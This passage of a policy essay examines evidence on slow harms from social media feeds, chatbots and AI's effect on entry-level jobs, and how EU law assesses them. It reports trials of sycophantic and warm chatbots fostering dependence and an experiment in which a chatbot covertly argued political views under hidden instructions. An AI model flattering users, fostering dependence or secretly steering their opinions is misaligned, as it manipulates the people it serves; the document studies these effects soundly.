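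These studies also match the Commission's cases poorly in other ways. The deactivation experiments mostly involved adults, and the college study covered students in the years before Facebook introduced its News Feed. The experiments also removed an entire app, so they cannot show how much of the effect comes from autoplay or repeated recommendations. A person who leaves while her friends stay may feel left out, which would hide a benefit she would have had if everyone had left together.

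On this evidence, some young users are likely to be harmed, but a large average effect is unlikely. That is enough for Article 34, which covers foreseeable effects. In Gillard's terms, the scientific dispute is about how much weight the harm should get, not whether it belongs in the assessment. The evidence is a weaker basis for any particular remedy, since nobody outside the companies has measured what switching off autoplay would achieve.

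### An experiment TikTok had already run

The companies are in a much better position to measure this. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review that Bloomberg reported in August 2026. TikTok had changed its algorithm to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld the change from a control group of about 10% of its users. The review concerned one member of that group, Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. In his last two weeks he viewed more than 7,500 videos, 73% of which had themes of sadness or personal struggles.

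We can't tell from a single death what the feed caused, because we don't know what would have happened to the same boy with a different feed. But TikTok could have learned a good deal about users in general from the control group. By the rule of thumb used earlier for colonoscopies, detecting a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, about the size of the Instagram effect, takes around 10,000 people in each group (16 ÷ 0.04²). Ten per cent of TikTok's users would be many millions. The company could have produced better evidence on repetition than any outside study if it had asked a small sample from each group about their mood and sleep.

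Two US senators, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, accuse TikTok of withholding the protection to see whether it would hurt the company's finances. Using a control group is not wrong in itself when nobody knows whether a measure works, but a medical trial would have to obtain consent, measure a health outcome, and have a rule for stopping early. A test that measured only engagement would have exposed people to the risk without measuring its size.

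Article 34 arguably lets the Commission press for such evidence. It requires each provider to assess its own service specifically, and a provider that constantly runs experiments on its feed would struggle to explain why none of them measured wellbeing.

### The American cases

American plaintiffs have sued these companies directly. In a negligence case, a plaintiff normally has to show that a reasonable company would have foreseen the kind of harm and that the company's conduct helped cause the injury. The European Commission does not have to prove that any particular user was injured or what caused the injury.

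Stokel-Walker reports that TikTok avoided a judgment in one such case by settling shortly before the Commission's February announcement. It later settled another case in Alabama. A settlement involves no ruling on foreseeability. Morgan wrote in July that American courts had just found both Meta and TikTok liable for addictive design, although these two TikTok cases ended in settlements. Even a finding of liability may not involve foreseeability. A negligence verdict usually does, but a state that sues under a consumer protection law may only need to prove that the company misled people about safety.

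European users may eventually bring claims of their own. Under recital 121 of the Act, a provider is liable for damage its infringements cause users. A final decision against TikTok would make the infringement easier to prove, and the company's risk reports would make it hard to deny that the harm was foreseeable. Claimants would still have to show that the feed, rather than something else in their lives, made them ill.

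## Chatbots and slow psychological harm

Chatbots, like feeds, raise concerns about gradual harm. A feed selects other people's posts, while a chatbot writes every reply for one user, often about that user's private life. Each reply may be unobjectionable, yet months of them might leave someone dependent on the chatbot, more isolated, or convinced of things they would not otherwise have believed. Since 2025, several teams have tested for some of these effects by randomly assigning people to different chatbots for weeks at a time.

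### How harmless replies might add up

Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings. People compare two replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A rating records whether a reply pleased someone at that moment, which may be a poor guide to whether a thousand similar replies would be good for them. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by Google researchers, calls this narrow focus on immediate preferences "alignment myopia".

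Earlier research suggests several suspected pathways to slow psychological harm. A chatbot is available at any hour and rarely sounds angry or disappointed, so a person who uses it to calm down may become less able to tolerate delay or disagreement. Friends, who want something in return for their sympathy, may begin to seem like hard work by comparison. A chatbot that keeps agreeing can strengthen a mistaken belief, or in extreme cases a delusion, a little each time. But the same replies can relieve loneliness or help someone rehearse a difficult conversation, which is why people rate them highly.

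A benchmark that scores single replies would rightly rate a kind answer to a lonely person highly. Any harm would be a change in the person between conversations, which the transcript does not show. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who shows signs of poor mental health ten times. These may reflect curiosity if they all occur in one conversation, but may point to a serious problem if they are spread over ten weekly conversations, even though the amount of text is about the same.

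### What the trials found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the first large trial, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Surveys measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

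On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Neither change is strong evidence about ChatGPT's effects, because every group used it and the time of year could explain both. People assigned to personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who could choose their topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Voice users did a little better than text users after the researchers adjusted for time spent. That adjustment is questionable because the voices led people to talk for longer, and adjusting for something the treatment changed can bias a randomised comparison.

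The most worrying result was that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, even after adjusting for how they had started. But the researchers did not assign daily time, so some people may have talked to the chatbot more because their month was going badly. The trial also included few very heavy users. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, and the maximum was under 28.

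In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's warmth by adjusting the internal workings of an open model. The five versions ranged from a cold, formal one to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed a personal interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final survey a month later.

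The two samples show that a test of one conversation would miss effects that appear after a month of use. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But after a month, users of the warm versions had a stronger wish for future AI companionship, by about 6 points, and were somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect on either.

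About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that a warm chatbot produces one additional case of this pattern for every 23 users, or for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional. The cases were identified from participants' ratings, not from clinical diagnoses. Warmth had no detectable effect on standard measures of depression, anxiety, loneliness or wellbeing.

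People who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health at the end than people who debated politics. Compared with the single-conversation sample, the political group improved and the emotional group stayed the same. The emotional conversations may therefore have taken up time without doing harm, although the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two samples.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm whatever the user thinks. In its longest study, 1,364 Americans either used no chatbot or had twelve conversations over three weeks with one that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. The conversations were about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship. People with the affirming chatbot rated their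 satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those with the neutral one. The affirming chatbot's users also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family.

The researchers asked about satisfaction only in the surveys between the first and the last, which the group without a chatbot did not complete. The result therefore shows that flattery is worse than neutrality, but not whether either is worse than no chatbot. It still matters to developers because many users prefer flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try all three styles without labels, 55% most wanted to continue with the affirming one.

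| Trial | Comparison | Outcome | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold chatbot | Emotional health | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold chatbot | Social health | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| Kirk and colleagues | Emotional or political topics | Emotional health | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.01) |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirming or neutral chatbot | Satisfaction with social contact | −0.20 |
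| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirming or neutral chatbot | Time spent with others | −0.03, not significant |

Except for the difference in satisfaction with social contact, these differences are no larger than those in the social media experiments. They appeared after only three or four weeks of short conversations, and nobody knows whether they would grow, level off or fade over several years.

A chatbot's design and purpose probably matter a good deal. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a semester-long randomised trial of an AI programme meant to improve students' wellbeing. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster among students who had the programme. Giving a chatbot information about its user may have its own effects. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked chatbots for advice on five consecutive days, and those with a personalised version differed in how they sought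 advice and shared information. In Kirk's trial, however, the version with memory had little effect on most outcomes.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Another fear is that a company could secretly instruct its chatbot to push millions of users towards a political view. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service to test this. They let 3,160 American voters get used to it for four weeks and then ran an eight-week experiment. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

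The eight weeks shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point over the eight weeks and by 21 points in the single conversation.

The covert arguments often failed to reach users. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, just a third of the group had seen any mention of it, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never saw an argument. Among people who received at least one, the estimated effect was only 0.068. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but did not change their minds more. The weekly surveys also showed no sign that the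 effect built up gradually.

The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, an effect of 0.168 had fallen to 0.101 three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.22, still more than six times the covert effect.

In ordinary life, covert persuasion by chatbots did not prove to be the serious delayed harm that many assessors would have expected. Their expectation would have been reasonable, since laboratory studies had repeatedly found chatbots persuasive, but as with the Glasgow supermarket, a sensible mechanism and published evidence were not enough to predict what happened. The studies correctly showed what happens in a persuasive conversation but did not measure how often people have one.

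A determined company might achieve a larger effect, because Velez and colleagues kept their instructions restrained, did not train the model itself to persuade, and used participants who knew they were in a study. But they chose an issue on which few Americans hold firm views, so the effect would probably be smaller on a more divisive one. They add that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

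The result is weak evidence about dependence or isolation. Basic income came up in about one conversation in thirty, but a chatbot can be warm or flattering in every reply. Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose customers, whereas making a chatbot more flattering may attract them.

### Why surveys cannot settle the question

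Surveys cover far more people than trials and include those who use chatbots heavily by choice. Ibrahim and colleagues cite recent surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to more anxiety and depression, but note that the direction of the link is unclear. As with social media, people who already feel worse may use chatbots more.

Such a link can look strong even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Suppose that 30 of 100 young people are already lonely, and that 40% of the lonely ones use AI as a friend, compared with 20% of the others. There are then 26 users, of whom 12 are lonely (46%), and 74 non-users, of whom 18 are lonely (24%). In a survey, loneliness would be almost twice as common among users as among non-users.

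Surveying the same people twice lets researchers account for how lonely each person was at the start. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) did this and found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently through less contact with other people. This fits the suspected pathway from chatbot use to isolation, but the same pattern could appear if someone moved to a new city between the two surveys, lost touch with friends and talked to a chatbot instead.

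### Following users over time

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to measure changes in users as routinely as they now measure the quality of replies. They propose collections of conversations that span months, software that estimates a person's state of mind from successive conversations, and training methods that use both. A program might track signs of dependence from week to week and detect when they begin to rise quickly. The chatbot could then adjust its behaviour before the user came to harm.

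The paper acknowledges that text is a weak substitute for a validated questionnaire, since someone who never mentions feeling low may still be depressed. Its proposal would also involve continuous psychological monitoring of private conversations. The paper recommends privacy-preserving logs and renewing users' consent during a study, but many users might still reasonably refuse.

Other sources of data have different weaknesses. Trials can show causation, but they are short and people drop out. Records of ordinary use are more realistic, but companies hold most of them, and researchers cannot use them to separate the chatbot's effect from everything else in a person's life. Researchers can also have an AI model play the user, which exposes nobody to harm, but simulated users become less realistic over long periods.

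A developer could combine the strengths of trials and ordinary records by running a trial inside its own product. It could randomly assign consenting users to the usual version or a less affirming one, and ask both groups a few questions every three months. Detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, the size of the topic effect in Kirk's trial, would take about 4,400 people in each group by the rule of thumb used earlier for TikTok (16 ÷ 0.06²). That is a tiny fraction of any major chatbot's users, and no one would need to read the participants' conversations.

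Denton and colleagues argue that even good evidence of this kind arrives too late. Long studies are hard to run on a large scale, and a change in someone's life is hard to trace to a particular behaviour of the model. By the time results appear, the developer has finished the model, so the findings rarely influence its training data, objectives or the tests it has to pass.

The trials partly support this. Ibrahim's team ran its experiments between January and April 2026 on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Velez's team was quicker, publishing two months after its last survey, but it too could only study models already on the market.

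But evidence about a trait can still be useful after the model it came from has been replaced. Kirk's team scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how strongly they seek a relationship with the user. The scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model scored a little over halfway between the trial's unmodified model and the moderately warm version that produced the most attachment. A developer could score a new model in the same way before release and use the trial's results to estimate its likely effect, much as the Sheffield team used old purchase data to forecast the effect of a new price. The estimate would be rough, since people may respond differently to a much more capable model, but the developer would not have to wait for another trial.

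*Alignment Myopia* is less convincing on how serious the harms are. It cites the OpenAI and MIT trial as evidence of long-term withdrawal and loneliness, but that trial lasted four weeks and could not show that heavy use caused either. Its warning about remedies is better founded. Social media companies that moved beyond counting clicks often chose long-term retention as their measure of value, but retention is also very high among dependent users. Measuring wellbeing instead requires someone to decide what is good for users, including those who say they are happy with a flattering chatbot.

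### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must then assess and reduce the same kinds of systemic risk that TikTok and Meta must, including risks to users' mental wellbeing. As of early December 2026 these duties had not begun, so there was no assessment under them to examine.

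It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the assessment has to cover. OpenAI reports 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search, and people who confide in the chatbot probably seldom use it when they do so. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation narrowly, as covering ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversation. On that reading, OpenAI could leave almost every harm that the wellbeing trials examined out of its assessment.

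Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see room for a broader reading. Article 34 covers risks from a service and its "related systems", and they think the chat function arguably counts as one. Even if it doesn't, they argue, the article allows scrutiny of the underlying model, because its design affects the information that reaches users. But they point out that OpenAI could cite the precedent of Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. The German legal scholar Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the classification defensible but expects its consequences to depend on how the Commission applies it, since ChatGPT works differently from an ordinary search engine.

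The broader reading seems to fit the law's purpose better. A user can ask for a train time and then for marriage advice in the same conversation, and it would be odd if the duty to assess effects on mental wellbeing covered only the first request. Whether a court would agree is uncertain, because the Commission classified the chatbot as a search engine, and a company can argue that its duties cover only the search function.

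Designation could also ease the shortage of data. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that once the duties apply, approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. However, the same dispute may arise over whether that data includes chats without a search.

If the duty does extend to chat, OpenAI could hardly call emotional dependence unforeseeable, because four of its staff co-wrote the 2025 trial that measured it. OpenAI also could not rely on that trial alone, because a month of five-minute conversations with GPT-4o is weak evidence about people who now talk to a newer model for hours.

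## AI and entry-level jobs

To test whether a chatbot makes users dependent, its developer can give some of them a different version. This method can't show whether AI leaves fewer jobs for beginners, because that depends on thousands of employers who buy AI from many companies. No single output causes the harm, and one developer acting alone could hardly prevent it.

### From cheaper tasks to fewer experts

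The suspected pathway starts when AI lowers the cost of routine office work, such as drafting standard letters or fixing simple software faults. Junior staff do much of this work, so employers may hire fewer of them. Because juniors learn by doing it, fewer people would then be trained, and years later there may be too few experts.

Employers have little reason to account for the delayed effects of hiring fewer beginners. Training a beginner costs money, and a competitor may then hire that person away. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves the full cost of training them but bears only part of any later shortage of experienced workers.

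The delay also makes the harm slow to repair. Suppose a profession takes on 1,000 beginners a year, of whom 300 become experts after ten years. If employers cut the intake by 19% and nothing else changes, then a decade later the profession will gain only 243 experts a year. Restoring the intake at that point would take another decade to raise the number. AI might still prevent a shortage by helping people learn faster or by reducing the number of experts a profession needs.

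| Step | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI makes routine tasks cheaper or faster | Good for some work, such as coding and customer service, with exceptions |
| Employers hire fewer juniors | A measured fall in the United States, with a disputed cause; no sign of one in Danish records to 2024 |
| Fewer people get early training | Economic theory |
| Fewer people become experts | Too early to observe |
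| Fewer students choose the field | A reported fall in US computer science, with an unknown cause |

### What employment records show

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a revision of a 2025 paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how many of a job's tasks a language model could do or speed up.

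OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. From then until June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the less exposed occupations serve as the counterfactual baseline, the shortfall is about 19%:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because more young workers left or lost their jobs.

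*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found a similar pattern in government records. In the fifth of industry and state combinations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but stayed stable in less exposed industries. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only in proportion to a smaller young workforce.

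Evidence from Denmark differs. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official data on pay and hours. They used difference-in-differences, comparing changes in outcomes for people and workplaces that took up chatbots with changes for those that did not. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects above 2% on earnings or hours, and they found the same null result for early-career jobs. A later version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, adds that employers had reorganised tasks and that people who adopted chatbots were moving into better-paid occupations, though too few to change average earnings.

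The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looked for disruption across the whole US economy. Its researchers report in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations changed slightly faster than it did after the arrival of computers or the internet, but this faster change began before ChatGPT was released.

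*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), a newer study, covers the summer of 2026, when a class of graduates entered the job market after AI use at work had become more widespread. It uses the government's monthly household survey to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Unemployment among the recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to either group. Counting those who wanted a job but had not been looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this wider measure did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

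| Study | Latest data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | Young workers in more and less exposed occupations | 19% shortfall in employment |
| Tucker | Mid-2025 | Young workers in more and less exposed industries | 12% fall in employment |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | 2024 | Danish workers and workplaces with and without chatbots | No effect above 2% on pay or hours |
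| Yale Budget Lab | 2025 | Mix of occupations now and in earlier periods | No clear disruption |
| Fairlie and Wu | August 2026 | Recent graduates, older graduates and young non-graduates | No significant rise in unemployment |

### Why the results differ

Some of these results are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11% fall in employment among those workers amounts to at most 0.6% of all jobs (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11), which would hardly show in the Budget Lab's figures. Its researchers acknowledge that their method would detect a large disruption but could miss a small one. Fairlie and Wu's measure could also miss the change, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed, and total employment of young workers in the ADP sample fell by only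 2%.

The Danish comparison of employers with and without chatbots would mostly miss a drop in junior hiring if all employers in an occupation cut back because they expect AI to improve. The data also stop in 2024, before many employers could hand AI agents whole tasks. Danish employers may simply have responded differently, too.

Researchers also disagree about which jobs to call exposed. An exposure rating estimates what AI could do in a job, while usage data record what people ask it to do. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on usage. The payroll result depends less on the choice of rating, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar fall among the youngest workers when they used five other measures.

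The main rival explanation is interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher borrowing costs discourage hiring. According to the Brookings review, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job advertisements in exposed occupations were already falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths hardly changed (17.8% instead of 17.9%). Their sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may understate the effect on office work. Tucker estimates that interest rate changes could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment.

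Earlier over-hiring explains another part of the change in employment, but probably not the recent decline. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom and brought the gap back near its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. A correction for over-hiring should have ended there, but the decline continued for more than three years.

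Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for this cuts the gap from 18% to 9%. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work brings it to 8%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Whether to adjust for education depends on why graduates are doing worse. If AI replaces knowledge that people learn from textbooks, education is part of how AI reduces hiring, and adjusting for it removes a real effect. If graduates are struggling because the pandemic disrupted their studies, the adjustment is right.

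The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13% in the ADP sample but 2% in a large Census Bureau survey, where the confidence interval included zero. In professional, information and financial services, the two estimates were close, at 23% and 21%.

The fall in junior hiring in American offices therefore looks real, and AI probably contributed. The best evidence for AI's role comes from data published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on whether people use Claude to do a task for them (automating use) or to help them do it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of additional automating use. Among those over 50, the difference was under one point and not statistically significant. Interest rates would not obviously produce this difference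 between age groups, but the evidence is still a correlation, and the size of AI's contribution is uncertain.

### Forecasts of job losses

The 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate roughly half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Other industry leaders have been less pessimistic. Fairlie and Wu report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred. In 2026 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips, called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense".

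A steady decline that halved the number of jobs in five years would remove about 13% of them each year. Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*, reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs fell by 3% in the year to July 2026. Five years at that rate would remove about 14%. The comparison is rough because employment of young workers is only a proxy for entry-level jobs, and AI may not have caused all of the 3% fall. Losses could also speed up as models improve, so it is too early to say that Amodei is wrong.

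His forecast includes a number and a date, unlike most of the environmental forecasts in Culhane's audit. But a prediction that AI "could" do something is compatible with any outcome. To make his forecast testable, he would have to specify the occupations, the starting number of jobs and how likely he thinks the loss is. Each of these leaders also sells AI or the chips for it, so none is a neutral forecaster.

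### Fewer computer science students

Prospective students may change their plans before anyone knows how AI has affected entry-level jobs. Enrolment in US computer science fell in autumn 2026, and worry about losing entry-level jobs to AI is one possible reason.

Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), so a general decline in undergraduate numbers cannot explain the drop. Graduate numbers are weaker evidence of AI's effect. Quinn (2026), in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*, reports a wider decline in new graduate students across science, engineering and health between 2024 and 2025. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions affordability and limits on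 federal graduate loans as well as uncertainty about AI in technology fields.

To attribute the fall in enrolment to AI, researchers would need to compare it with enrolment in subjects that attract similar students and lead to similar pay but are less exposed, perhaps civil engineering. They would also need to ask applicants for their reasons when they apply, since people who explain a choice years later may repeat what they have since read. Comparing colleges could separate the effect of lost jobs from the effect of headlines. If enrolment fell most where local employers had cut junior posts, students were probably responding to the job market. If it fell equally everywhere, news coverage would be a likelier cause.

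This distinction matters because forecasts can discourage students from studying computer science, an example of the performative prediction that also occurs in lending. Most students who started a four-year degree in 2026 will graduate in 2030, when Amodei's five years end. If fewer of them study computer science, employers will hire fewer junior programmers even if they want just as many, and someone who looks only at employment could wrongly attribute the drop to automation. Some of the students who choose another subject will not be harmed, because it will offer them better prospects.

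### One region, four suppliers

A developer's own assessment cannot settle how much harm the developer did. Suppose that junior office jobs in a hypothetical region fall from 10,000 in 2022 to 8,500 in 2026, and that economists attribute 200 to 400 of the 1,500 lost jobs to interest rates, 300 to 600 to the end of over-hiring, and up to 300 to remote work. If AI caused all the other losses, it eliminated between 200 and 1,000 jobs.

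Even that range is based on the assumption that the causes act separately. A firm might have bought AI only because higher interest rates forced it to save money, in which case the job would have survived if either cause had been absent.

Suppose the true figure for AI is 600 and four companies supply all the AI in the region. Supplier A has half the market, but its customers mostly use AI to help their staff, while Supplier B's customers more often use it to replace junior work.

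| Supplier | Share of all AI use | Part of its use that replaces junior work | Jobs lost, divided by all use | Jobs lost, divided by replacing use | Jobs saved if it alone had stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 300 | 100 | 10 |
| B | 30% | 50% | 180 | 300 | 30 |
| C | 15% | 40% | 90 | 120 | 12 |
| D | 5% | 80% | 30 | 80 | 8 |

The last column assumes that if one supplier had not existed, its customers would have bought nine tenths of the same job-replacing work from the others. Supplier A could defend an estimate of 300, 100 or 10 jobs. Uncertainty about the regional total widens its range to between about 3 and 500 jobs.

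A company would naturally choose the last column, which uses the ordinary counterfactual baseline. But those four figures add up to only 60, so if every supplier honestly assessed itself this way, 540 of the 600 lost jobs would appear in no assessment. The Horse Hill case raised a milder version of the problem, because other producers would have replaced part of the oil. Dividing the total among suppliers by use avoids the gap, but to do that a supplier needs its competitors' sales figures and someone else's estimate of the total.

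### Public statistics and private usage data

A government or statistical agency could estimate the combined effect without first dividing it among suppliers. Governments need this estimate to decide whether to subsidise training. An agency can compel employers to answer, and it does not sell AI products.

American statistics are not yet good enough to track AI's effects on entry-level jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would cover all jobs, at frequent intervals, with each worker's age and occupation. The household survey that Fairlie and Wu used records occupations but is too small to study narrow age groups, and Tucker had to compare industries. Adding an occupation code to the payroll reports that employers already file would fill much of the gap, at some cost to employers.

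*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to follow AI-related job losses, in collaboration with the state's employment department. Claims arrive quickly and do not depend on which company supplied the AI. But people generally need a recent job to qualify, so graduates who were never hired do not appear. If employers are mainly cutting junior jobs by not filling them, the tracker will miss much of the harm.

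Agencies also cannot see what people ask AI to do, although developers can. Without Anthropic's data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not have separated use that automates work from use that helps people do it. The Yale researchers want Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers to share comparable data, because data from one company gives only a partial view. Most of Claude's chatbot use was for coding and writing. About 77% of business tasks sent through Anthropic's programming interface were automated, while about half of chatbot use helped people with their own work.

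Data from AI developers have an obvious weakness as evidence about those same developers. Anthropic, for example, uses its own model, Claude, to classify the conversations and decides what to publish. Usage data also don't show whom an employer decided not to hire.

Payroll data and AI usage data would be much more useful together. ADP hides employers' identities, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not check whether the firms that used the most AI were the ones that hired fewer juniors. A statistical agency knows who the employers are and has long experience of keeping such records confidential. Each AI supplier could give the agency annual usage totals for every business customer, with automation counted separately from other uses, and the agency could link these totals to hiring without publicly naming any customer. This would test the link between AI and hiring far more directly than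 using an occupation's average exposure, though it would not prove causation, because firms that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in other ways.

Neither source yet covers the later steps, from hiring to training and expertise. An agency could start now by recording what work and training junior employees receive in 2026, then check in 2036 how many of them hold senior posts. Without this baseline, a later shortage of experts will be as hard to attribute to a cause as the current fall in junior jobs.

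## What developers of general-purpose models must assess before release

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess "systemic risks" before they put a model on the European market. They therefore have to look for harm earlier than a statistical agency, which can count lost junior jobs only after employers have stopped hiring. This duty could cover harm that arises when thousands of companies and millions of people use the same model. Its scope depends on how the Act defines systemic risk and on a code of practice that turns the definition into steps.

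### The definition of systemic risk

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model and their customers.

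The reference to high-impact capabilities narrows the definition most. According to the European Commission, these are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The AI Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). A risk that older and weaker models create just as easily is arguably not systemic under this definition, however many people it affects. The Digital Services Act has no such condition, so the Commission can object to TikTok's autoplay without having to show that it uses advanced technology.

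### The steps in the code of practice

Independent experts drafted the code, which the Commission published in 2025. It is voluntary, but a developer that does not follow it has to show some other way of meeting the Act's requirements. Its chapter on safety and security, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to models with systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, a signatory must:

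1. identify the systemic risks that stem from the model and write scenarios for each;
2. analyse each risk, by gathering outside research, testing the model, modelling how the harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity;
3. decide whether the risks are acceptable, allowing a safety margin;
4. if they are not, withhold or restrict the model, reduce the risks and assess them again.

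The developer must then justify its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. After release, the developer must keep monitoring the model's effects, for example through user feedback, privacy-preserving logs or joint studies with universities.

The procedure's rules on risk estimates and safety margins matter for indirect harm. Developers may estimate risk as a number or with a word such as "moderate", so they can comply with a forecast that nobody could later prove wrong. The safety margin must account for how accurate similar past assessments were. This is a good requirement, but few people have checked such forecasts in any field, and a developer that rated every past risk "moderate" will have little to check.

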